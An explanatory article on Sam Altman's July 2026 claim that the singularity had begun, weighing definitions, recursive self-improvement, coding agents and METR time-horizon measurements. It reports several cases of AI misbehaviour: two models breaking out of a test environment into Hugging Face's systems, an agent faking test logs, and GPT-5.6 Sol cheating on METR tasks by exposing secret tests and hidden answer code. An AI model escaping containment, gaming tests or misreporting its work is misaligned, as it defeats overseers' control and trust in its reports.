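# Coding agents and the compute buildout as Sam Altman's grounds for saying the singularity had begun (July 2026)

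## What Altman said, and two meanings of "singularity"

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence advances so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer what follows. Most writers on the subject have placed it in the future. Altman based his claim mainly on coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out software work, and on the money that companies were putting into computing capacity. How far those developments support his claim depends on what he meant by "singularity".

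Altman made the remark in passing during an interview that was mainly about founding companies. The interview, Ti Morse's *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (2026), runs about 70 minutes and is part of a series of conversations with entrepreneurs. News outlets transcribed the remark slightly differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) has "We're now", while other outlets have "We are now".

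*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as adding, "This is the moment." Altman recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, over lunch "in a very not-serious way". He said he had been waiting for it his whole life and expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He also said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had begun to think about what might come next. He called the futures that some other companies describe "quite terrifying", without naming the companies, and promised to push against those futures. Much of the coverage tied the remark to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman did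 not define the singularity in any of the passages that reporters quoted.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The central argument dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The explosion might not follow, however, because improvements might become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, and the process would then slow down. Confirming Good's scenario would require observing an AI that designs AI better than the best human engineers do, and then a successor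 that is even better at designing AI because of the first AI's work.

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge attached the word "singularity" to this idea in a 1993 essay. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) summarises the definition as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence and beginning to improve itself, with the resulting acceleration too rapid for people to predict or control. Vinge expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His version requires more evidence than Good's because, besides machines that outperform people and repeatedly improve themselves, an observer would have to find that well-informed people were losing their ability to forecast or direct what AI did next.

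The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value tends to infinity. Here, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, the function is the rate of progress. Ordinary exponential growth has no such point. If a measure of ability *x* grows in proportion to its size, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, it doubles at regular intervals and is finite on every date. If it grows in proportion to its square, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *x* reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(*kx*₀), where *x*₀ is its starting value. Nothing physical reaches infinity, but the comparison distinguishes growth that is merely fast from growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, a difference that talk of "exponential progress" tends to obscure.

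The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do, and that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. He reserves the name Singularity for the later event. The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book when it came out and reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He identified the key to Kurzweil's case for thinking machines as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on a long, steady trend in the cost of computing, whereas Good's depends on a machine that takes over its designers' job. Kurzweil's version also includes humans in the outcome. To confirm it, one would have to observe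 AI that matches people at everything and, later, people whose thinking runs partly on machines, which by his dates is still almost two decades away.

### The loop in today's systems

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the current name for the process Good described, in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build an even better one. "Full" RSI needs little or no human direction. An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in ability that would follow if each round of improvement made the next one faster or larger. RSI does not guarantee an explosion, because the rounds can continue without getting faster or larger.

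In the systems that OpenAI and its competitors build, the loop would have to pass through several stages. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, mostly by having the model predict enormous quantities of text. Post-training then turns this general text predictor into a useful assistant or agent, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Inference means running the finished model. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that works through a software task in many steps, with tools that let it, for example, edit files and run programs. All these stages use compute, meaning computing capacity for AI, which people in the industry measure in chips, operations or gigawatts of data-centre power.

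Riemer and Peter stress that a model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the loop would have to go from one model to the next rather than consist of a single model getting smarter as it works. Agents write code, prepare training data and carry out experiments. A new training run uses the results, and the new model powers the agents that work on its successor. People can take part at any step. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. It judged that the industry had not achieved full RSI.

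### Two readings of the claim

Altman could have meant that AI now improves AI in a loop that speeds itself up (the self-improvement reading), or that people, AI, money and machines together drive a long, continuous acceleration with no single threshold (the gradual reading).

ABC News reported the remark in the self-improvement sense. Its story began by saying that Altman claims AI has reached "a long-sought threshold in which the technology can improve itself". But Altman doesn't mention AI improving AI in any of the words ABC News quotes. He talks about the arrival of the singularity, the old lunchtime conversations, his hopes for the world and his dislike of other companies' visions. He doesn't mention it in the further quotations in Quiroz-Gutierrez and Axios either. ABC News seems to have replaced the word "singularity" with its textbook definition. The substitution is understandable,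 since self-improvement is part of what Vinge meant, but it turned a loose remark into a specific technical claim.

Altman's earlier writing favours the gradual reading. *The Gentle Singularity*, his essay of June 2025, declared that "the takeoff has started" but described AI's part in its own development as only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and they dispute whether it would be slow or fast. Fortune (2025) placed Altman in the slow camp, or at least the "slowish" one, and noted that he was not yet claiming fully automated self-improvement. His phrase "This is the moment" sounds more like the announcement of a threshold, though it could also be just enthusiasm.

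Altman returned to the subject in an episode of *The a16z Show*, the podcast of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December 2026. He agreed with "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco's technology industry, that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He also said that his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong for people" was "not super-high" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He wanted limits on how fast and how far the process could go.

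By talking about a button, Altman treated full RSI in December as a decision still to be made, so it is hard to believe he thought in July that it was already running. Both interviews are compatible with a partial loop that still involves people. But the December wording is awkward for the gradual reading too, because a singularity that had begun by July could not still be about to begin in December. Altman probably uses "singularity" for a period of extraordinarily rapid change and does not take much care over when it begins. The gradual reading fits his record better than the self-improvement reading does, though the difference between "in" and "on the eve of" is weak evidence of what he meant.

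### Has the word changed its meaning?

Matteo Wong argued in *The Atlantic* that Altman has changed what the word means. If so, he is not the only one. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now competes with it, had been saying since January 2026 that the singularity was under way, Axios reported. In the summer he offered a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things." That claim is about ability, and it could be true even if AI contributed nothing to its own development. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that it is still ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", although an exponential curve, in the mathematical sense, has no singularity.

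These men know what their laboratories have built but not released, so their opinions deserve some weight. But they also lead companies that depend on investors expecting rapid progress, and they use the same slogan to make quite different claims.

Critics of the looser usage complain that it makes the claim too easy to confirm. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that Kurzweil's singularity involves an unmistakable break, whereas Altman's begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, so each new capability could count as another sign that it has arrived. Riemer and Peter hold that the term has a precise meaning and that current systems do not meet it, because they are neither self-improving nor more intelligent than people in any general sense. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he would want to see AI setting its own goals and sustaining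 itself. He pointed out that in the Hugging Face incident, the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Jackson's condition is stricter than it needs to be. A machine with no goals of its own could design a better successor because its owners told it to, and Good's argument would still apply. The loop depends on who does the work of improvement and how much that work achieves. Where the goal came from matters a great deal for safety but doesn't affect the loop.

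The case for the gradual meaning is stronger than its critics allow, partly because of the term's history. Quiggin notes that the term apparently arose in discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In 1958, Ulam recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. His description doesn't mention self-improving machines. Vinge counted people working in close combination with computers among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. The word's history therefore doesn't rule out a process that still involves people.

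There is also no reason to expect AI research to stop needing people all at once. Suppose that AI did a fifth of the work of building its successor, then half, then nine-tenths. Progress could speed up markedly well before the last researcher became unnecessary, and any date chosen for "the" singularity would be arbitrary. The threshold in Vinge's definition has a similar problem. Riemer and Peter argue that there is no single scale of intelligence for both humans and machines. AI is far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that any child can do. They offer this as a reason to reject talk of a singularity altogether, but it is at least as good a reason to drop the threshold and keep the idea of accelerating progress.

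Ordinary life is a poor guide in either case. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to reach the rest of society, because companies have to reorganise their work and governments have to acquire expertise. The calm that Altman cites in support of a gentle singularity would therefore look much the same if a violent one had started last month. Sanders adds that many researchers doubt that a fast takeoff is close, because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world. Those limits affect the speed of the loop, which people outside the laboratories would also have trouble seeing.

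The gradual meaning leaves out what made the idea alarming. For von Neumann and Vinge, the singularity was a point past which the familiar course of human affairs came to an end. Rapid technological change alone is not so unusual, since the spread of railways or electricity would qualify. For "singularity" to mean more than that, AI progress has to be accelerating, partly because of AI's own contribution. Both conditions can be measured, at least roughly, by tracking how much of the work of building new models AI does, and whether better models arrive sooner, or improve by more, as that share grows. The self-improvement meaning can be tested with the same measurements, but it requires AI to do a far larger share of the work and clear evidence that the loop itself is speeding up.

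## Which developments Altman cited

Altman made his claim on *Relentless* while explaining what motivates him, and he did not argue for it. According to *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), he said that OpenAI's current work was the most interesting and important thing he could imagine, then made the remark about the singularity. Coding agents and compute count as his grounds because he kept returning to them in talks that year, though he never listed them as evidence. Altman himself linked the singularity to some of the developments that people now attach to his claim. He only mentioned others in the same conversation, and reporters added a few.

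### The *Relentless* interview

Morse's page for the episode has no transcript. The fullest written accounts are an article in 新智元, published the next day, and *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, from The VC Corner, a newsletter for founders. The 新智元 article translates Altman's remarks into Chinese and mixes them with commentary. The newsletter rearranges the interview into ten lessons and is careless with details. Its subtitle describes a two-week-old company doing a year's worth of work, but the text later describes a ten-week-old company building more than another did in a decade. The two accounts agree on the main points.

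Altman said OpenAI had fallen badly behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and that the standard advice was to leave a market that a rival already dominated. OpenAI's leaders asked the staff to try anyway, and Codex became a tool that many of the best engineers he knows use every day. 新智元 makes the broader claim that "most of the best programmers" use it. To free resources, OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, and a web browser. The VC Corner presents this as a lesson in asking for hard things, and Altman doesn't offer it as a sign of the singularity in either account.

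One company catching up with another would be weak evidence of self-improvement in any case, because it shows at most how fast a well-funded team can match a product that someone else has shown to be possible. It would support the self-improvement reading only if Codex had done much of the work of building its own successors.

When discussing jobs, Altman expected most occupations to adapt better than people fear, but he thought mathematics needed watching because it might go differently. 新智元 connects this comment with the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem that was refuted on 20 July after someone casually put it to Claude, Anthropic's model. The conjecture was that a map defined by polynomials has an inverse also defined by polynomials if a certain determinant, built from the map's derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A single map that meets this condition but sends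 two different points to the same place would refute it, and checking such an example takes only routine algebra. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, and it came from a competitor's model, so Altman was hardly promoting his own company's. But it has no direct bearing on whether AI is improving AI, and he used it to make a point about the future of a profession.

Altman came closest to giving a reason when he described how progress was unfolding. In 新智元's version, he said that everything is growing at a crazy exponential rate and that no single moment feels like the tipping point. Yet he also thought the present was a decisive period, like OpenAI's first days a decade ago, in which the curve could go one way or another. These remarks come close to stating the gradual reading, although they are hard to square with "This is the moment".

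Journalists supplied most of the other evidence. *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026), a Turkish report, places the remark about 17 minutes into the recording and says Altman based his view on coding, scientific research and complex problem-solving. This is Küstür's summary, and no quotation supports it. 新智元 lists recent AI feats, including the Jacobian result, but takes them from observations that had led Musk to declare, days earlier, that humanity was in the singularity. The VC Corner cites Anthropic's release schedule as "the proof", because the gap between leading models shrank from 444 days to weeks. This argument is the newsletter's own, and it is a poor one because a company chooses how large an improvement gets a new version number.

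### Other interviews of 2026

Altman had come closer to connecting coding agents with the singularity three months earlier. On 29 April, Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him at Stripe's annual conference. The transcript, *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), opens with Collison joking that Stripe had "arbitrarily decided" that the singularity began on 1 January, which made the day of the interview day 119. Altman said it did feel as if "we are somehow in the takeoff" and that he wouldn't fight the date. Collison then asked why some of Stripe's business figures had begun rising so steeply around the turn of the year. Altman replied that the models "got really good, especially for coding" at about that time and seemed to have reached some threshold. The connection is almost explicit, though it owes much to Collison's questions.

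Altman also said coding models improved when they did because of better reasoning, enough data and "enough of a feedback loop of people using it for code", which helped developers see where the models fell short. He added that companies find something much easier to do once they know it is possible. The feedback loop he described involves customers and OpenAI's staff, not AI that does research.

Later, Collison brought up the fear that AI companies would take over one industry after another in an "incredible positive feedback loop". Altman treated this as a question about business strategy and said that OpenAI wanted to be a low-margin supplier of intelligence, something like a utility. He didn't mention AI improving itself, though someone who thought this had already begun might well have done so at that point. He called the compute buildout the most expensive infrastructure project ever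 and justified the spending by customer demand for cheap intelligence, which he described as "effectively uncapped".

Compute was also a main subject of Altman's late-July interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best. According to the show notes, he discussed OpenAI's early decision to buy compute on a scale that "nobody thought was rational", a plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week, and Codex. The word "singularity" does not appear in the notes or the chapter titles. One chapter covers compute, research and data as bottlenecks, and another covers a possible compute glut within two years. If compute is a bottleneck, the pace of progress depends partly on money and construction crews, as it would on the gradual reading.

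Altman made his most concrete claim about coding agents at Startup School 2026, an event for founders, some time after the Hugging Face disclosure. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman: 3 months of work now takes 7 minutes* quotes him as saying that a coding agent could now build in "like seven minutes" what each company in his own start-up programme had built in three months. Products that were new twenty years ago are now familiar, and models can learn from many published examples of them. The speed-up might therefore not carry over to unsolved problems, which make up much of AI research.

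At the same event, he predicted that the next six months would feel "maybe equivalent to the last two years of model progress". Taken literally, that would make progress four times as fast. This is the closest thing in these talks to a testable forecast of acceleration, and the six months end in early 2027. In the published extracts, he does not connect the prediction with the singularity, but both readings of his singularity claim require some kind of acceleration.

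Altman's interview with the podcaster David Senra helps to explain why coding agents mattered so much to him. .TECH's *What Tech Founders Should Take From Sam Altman’s Sit-Down With David Senra*, which gives no date for the interview, reports that Altman concentrates on models and compute because he thinks cheap and abundant intelligence would largely solve the problems downstream. He called Sora a good product but said it used compute that mattered more for Codex. Giving up Sora is better evidence of what OpenAI believes than a podcast remark, but the company might have made the same choice simply because programmers pay well. Altman also admitted that he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that it never came.

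By December, Altman was also citing coding agents. Sanders reports that he pointed to start-ups in which two or three founders direct a huge fleet of agents, which he said had not been possible on that scale a year earlier.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman gave the reasoning missing from these interviews in an essay he published in June 2025. He opened it by saying that "we are past the event horizon", a reference to the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. His first reason was that existing systems were already "smarter than people in many ways" and greatly increased their users' output. He also believed that the least likely part of the work was over, because the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4 would carry the field a long way.

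Altman also suggested that the most important thing about advanced AI might be that "we can use it to do faster AI research". Scientists were already telling OpenAI that they were two or three times more productive than before. He said that if AI allowed people to do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He called this a "larval" form of self-improvement because AI was not yet rewriting its own code without help.

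Altman's argument moves from scientists' reports of a two- or threefold speed-up in their own work to the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. Those would be tenfold and 120-fold speed-ups. He did not say how many of the scientists studied AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected that if the scientists' figure were right, their wages should have doubled or tripled too. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the objection to a chatbot and passed on its answer that pay depends on contracts and bargaining and lags years behind output. That is a fair reply, but the figure still rests on the scientists' own reports.

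Altman described two further loops. In one, the economic value AI creates attracts investment in data centres that run more powerful AI. In the other, people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and those robots then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as machines took over the construction of data centres.

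The investment loop was operating by 2026, but it doesn't require AI to do any research. Suppose each unit of compute earns an income *r*, and companies spend a share *s* of it on more compute. The stock of compute, *C*, then grows according to d*C*/d*t* = *srC* (with *r* measured by how much new compute it would buy). This is ordinary exponential growth, as in any business that reinvests its profits. For the percentage rate to keep rising, each new data centre would have to earn more per unit of compute than the last, perhaps because its models were better. Investment therefore supports the gradual reading directly, but supports the self-improvement reading only indirectly, by paying for the chips on which research runs. The robot loop was still a forecast, and Altman thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

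Near the end of the essay, Altman explained why all this should feel gentle. Exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, but it is one smooth curve. The mathematics is right. If a quantity grows at a constant rate *k*, then after any interval *T* it is e^(*kT*) times as large as before, whatever the starting date, so the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point.

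An exponential curve looks the same from every point, so it gives no reason to choose one date over another as the start of the singularity. On that basis alone, Altman could have made his July 2026 claim just as truthfully in 2016. To show that something had begun, he needs evidence that the growth rate changed. Of the grounds he cited, only the jump in coding models around the end of 2025 and the speeding up of AI research point to such a change.

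Mowshowitz disputed the prediction of a gentle singularity on other grounds. He wrote that if the takeoff had begun, the normality of daily life was just the "calm before the storm", because the world would look strange only once superintelligence was built. He compared the future to the history of chess, where people working with computers could briefly beat computers playing alone, until the people no longer added anything. If AI research goes the same way, the partnership that Altman described in 2025 could be real but temporary.

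Researchers outside OpenAI had already built a small version of the step that Altman said AI had not yet taken. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent built by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The agent studied the record of its performance on a programming test, proposed one change to its own code, made the change and retook the test. The system archived working versions even when they scored lower, so that later attempts could build on them. After 80 generations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a standard test of software work, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements still helped when the researchers replaced the underlying language model, so the agent had improved the program around the model rather than the model itself. It also sometimes faked logs of tests it had not run.

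The table sets out where each development came up and how it became connected with the singularity.

| Development | Where Altman raised it | Who connected it with the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeding up AI research | "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025 | Altman |
| Loops through investment, data centres and robots | "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025 | Altman |
| Jump in coding models | Stripe conference, 29 April 2026 | Altman, prompted by Collison |
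| Exponential growth with no tipping point | *Relentless*, 25 July 2026 | Altman, by implication |
| Codex catching up with Claude Code | *Relentless*, 25 July 2026 | Reporters, citing progress in coding generally |
| AI results in mathematics | *Relentless*, 25 July 2026 | Musk and 新智元 |
| A gigawatt of new compute a week | Invest Like the Best, late July 2026 | Nobody directly; the 2025 essay supplies the argument |
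| Hugging Face incident | Startup School and Invest Like the Best, after 21 July 2026 | Reporters and Musk |

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. The two models were being tested on their cyber-security skills, and they apparently looked there for material to help them complete the test.

Altman's remark came out four days later, so the timing alone gave reporters a reason to connect the two. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was easy to see why Altman "might have a point" and then immediately described the break-in. The two were also related in substance, because losing control of AI is part of what Vinge and many later writers meant by the singularity. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, likened the episode to Mary Shelley's story of a creation that escapes its creator. Hoque added that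 Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had done the same thing. Such escapes were evidently rare, but not limited to OpenAI.

The published accounts of *Relentless* do not show Altman using the incident to support his claim. At Startup School he called it a failure of both security and alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) and admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes. He came closer to treating it as a milestone when, according to The AI Corner's summary, he said that ten years ago most people would have expected an AI to break out of its test environment only when it was close to superintelligence.

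Brian Jackson, the analyst who rejected the incident as proof, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the sandbox and losing control of the AI would be "part of the singularity". This was a larger concession than the headlines about his reply suggested. He said the other part, in which AI sets its own goals and sustains itself, "didn't happen at all".

Jackson is right about the facts of the incident. The case against treating it as proof is stronger than he made it, because it doesn't depend on his demand that the AI choose its own goals. The models were trying to do well on a test, and nothing they did made any AI better at building AI. The break-in provides almost no evidence about whether progress is speeding up, though it is alarming evidence about how capable the models are and how well OpenAI contained them.

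### Altman's commercial interest

Altman has obvious reasons to want people to believe him. OpenAI has been planning a share sale, and investors will pay more for a company they think is leading the greatest technological change in history. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and read his 2025 essay as an attempt to persuade as well as to inform. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, saying that many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future.

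Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, for reasons covered in one chapter of the Invest Like the Best interview, but the company still depends on investors to pay for its data centres. In September, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves. In December he called for limits on recursive self-improvement, which he told the podcast's hosts went against his instincts as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Warning that a product could become too powerful is also a way of praising it, so the call does not clearly count against the charge of salesmanship.

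Altman's commercial motive can be a reason to give his announcement no weight, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong. If he would have announced the singularity in July whether or not it had begun, hearing the announcement should leave a listener's confidence unchanged. People with no stake in OpenAI can test his more specific claims, such as the one about seven minutes of work by a coding agent, without relying on his word.

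## How coding agents work and how fast they improved

Since 2025, researchers outside OpenAI have tested coding agents mainly in two ways. They give the agents tasks that human experts have already been timed doing, and they compare how quickly programmers work with and without the agents. The two kinds of test have given quite different impressions of how useful the agents are, partly because a programmer's job includes more than the steps an agent carries out.

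### One task from start to finish

A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program, called a harness or scaffold, that turns some of the model's text into actions. Suppose a clinic's booking website shows appointments an hour late after the clocks change, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The harness sends the model this request, some standing instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as searching files, editing a file or running a command. When the model writes that it wants to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes that the task is finished.

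The model starts with no information about this website. It searches the code for anything related to time zones, opens the files that look relevant and reads the existing tests, which are short programs that check whether the main program gives the right answers. Then it writes a plan to add a test that reproduces the fault, correct the time conversion and run all the tests again. The plan is text that the model rereads at each later step, which helps it stay on task during a long job.

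After editing the code, the model has the harness run the tests. The new test passes, but two older ones now fail, and the error messages give the file and line of each failure. The model finds that the code for the clinic's reminder e-mails had relied on the wrong times, so it corrects that code too and runs the tests again. An agent that can test and correct its work doesn't need to get it right the first time, since a bad first attempt may waste only a minute or two.

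On a larger job, the main agent can give parts of the work to subagents, which are copies of a model with their own instructions. One might look for similar faults elsewhere while another checks the calendar export. They work in parallel and keep their reports to the main agent short, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Finally, a person reviews the changes and accepts them, rejects them or asks for more work. The reviewer may object to a problem that no test covers, such as a fix that works but makes the code hard to maintain.

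### Why software is good training material

Tests can check a program in seconds without human help, and an agent can practise on a copy of the software, where its mistakes do no harm. AI developers use both advantages in post-training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model might attempt the same task 16 times, with each attempt scoring 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If four attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training software then adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these differences, making the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can do only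 some of the time.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. This method is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for scientific research.

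Even in software, tests are an imperfect measure of what the programmer wants. Code that passes the tests without solving the problem earns the same reward as code that solves it, so training can encourage cheating as well as skill.

### Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021 for a model that completed lines of code. In May 2025 it relaunched Codex as an agent that carried out whole tasks on OpenAI's servers, using a version of its reasoning model o3. Anthropic had released a preview of Claude Code three months earlier, and Altman later admitted that OpenAI had struggled to close this lead.

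New models followed every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The November model could summarise its earlier work and continue from there, so it could handle jobs that involved more text than it could read at once. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In March, OpenAI added its specialised coding skills to its main general-purpose model with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 came next, and by the July *Relentless* interview, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

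OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The newsletter Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra could choose and train models, label data, deploy and debug entire systems, and direct subagents, including some that ran on other models. Latent.Space had early access, processed more than 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) with Astra, and described it as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. The account shows the range of work an agent could do by then, but it comes from enthusiastic users and has no comparison group.

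Anthropic still had a small lead in coding at that point. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models using indices that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164.

### Measuring ability in hours

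METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a person. This length indicates how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

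According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, for example, the task's length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. The agent then attempts each task six times.

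METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability *p* of success on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂*h* − log₂*t*)))

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the agent should succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks, 73% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks, 27% of eight-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. An employer who wants reliable work would care more about that length than about the four-hour horizon.

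The percentages are averages over very different kinds of tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that among tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

The longest horizon among existing models roughly doubled every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. A review on the blog emptysqua.re gives two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both from early 2025. Later models advanced faster:

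| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 75–350 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 h | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |

The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from METR's report on that model, and the figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

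These results offer some support for Altman's remark to Collison that coding models crossed a threshold around the turn of the year. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every two and a half months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, each doubling took almost five months, which is much closer to the old trend.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few long tasks and experts had only guessed how long many of them would take a person. In January 2026, METR had increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it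 had measured human times for only five of the 31.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The speed of improvement is therefore better established than the ability of any one model.

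Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady, because the same increase in human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons with the years before 2025, but it matters less for the models in the table, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

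### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, a month before the *Relentless* interview. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions, and the code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

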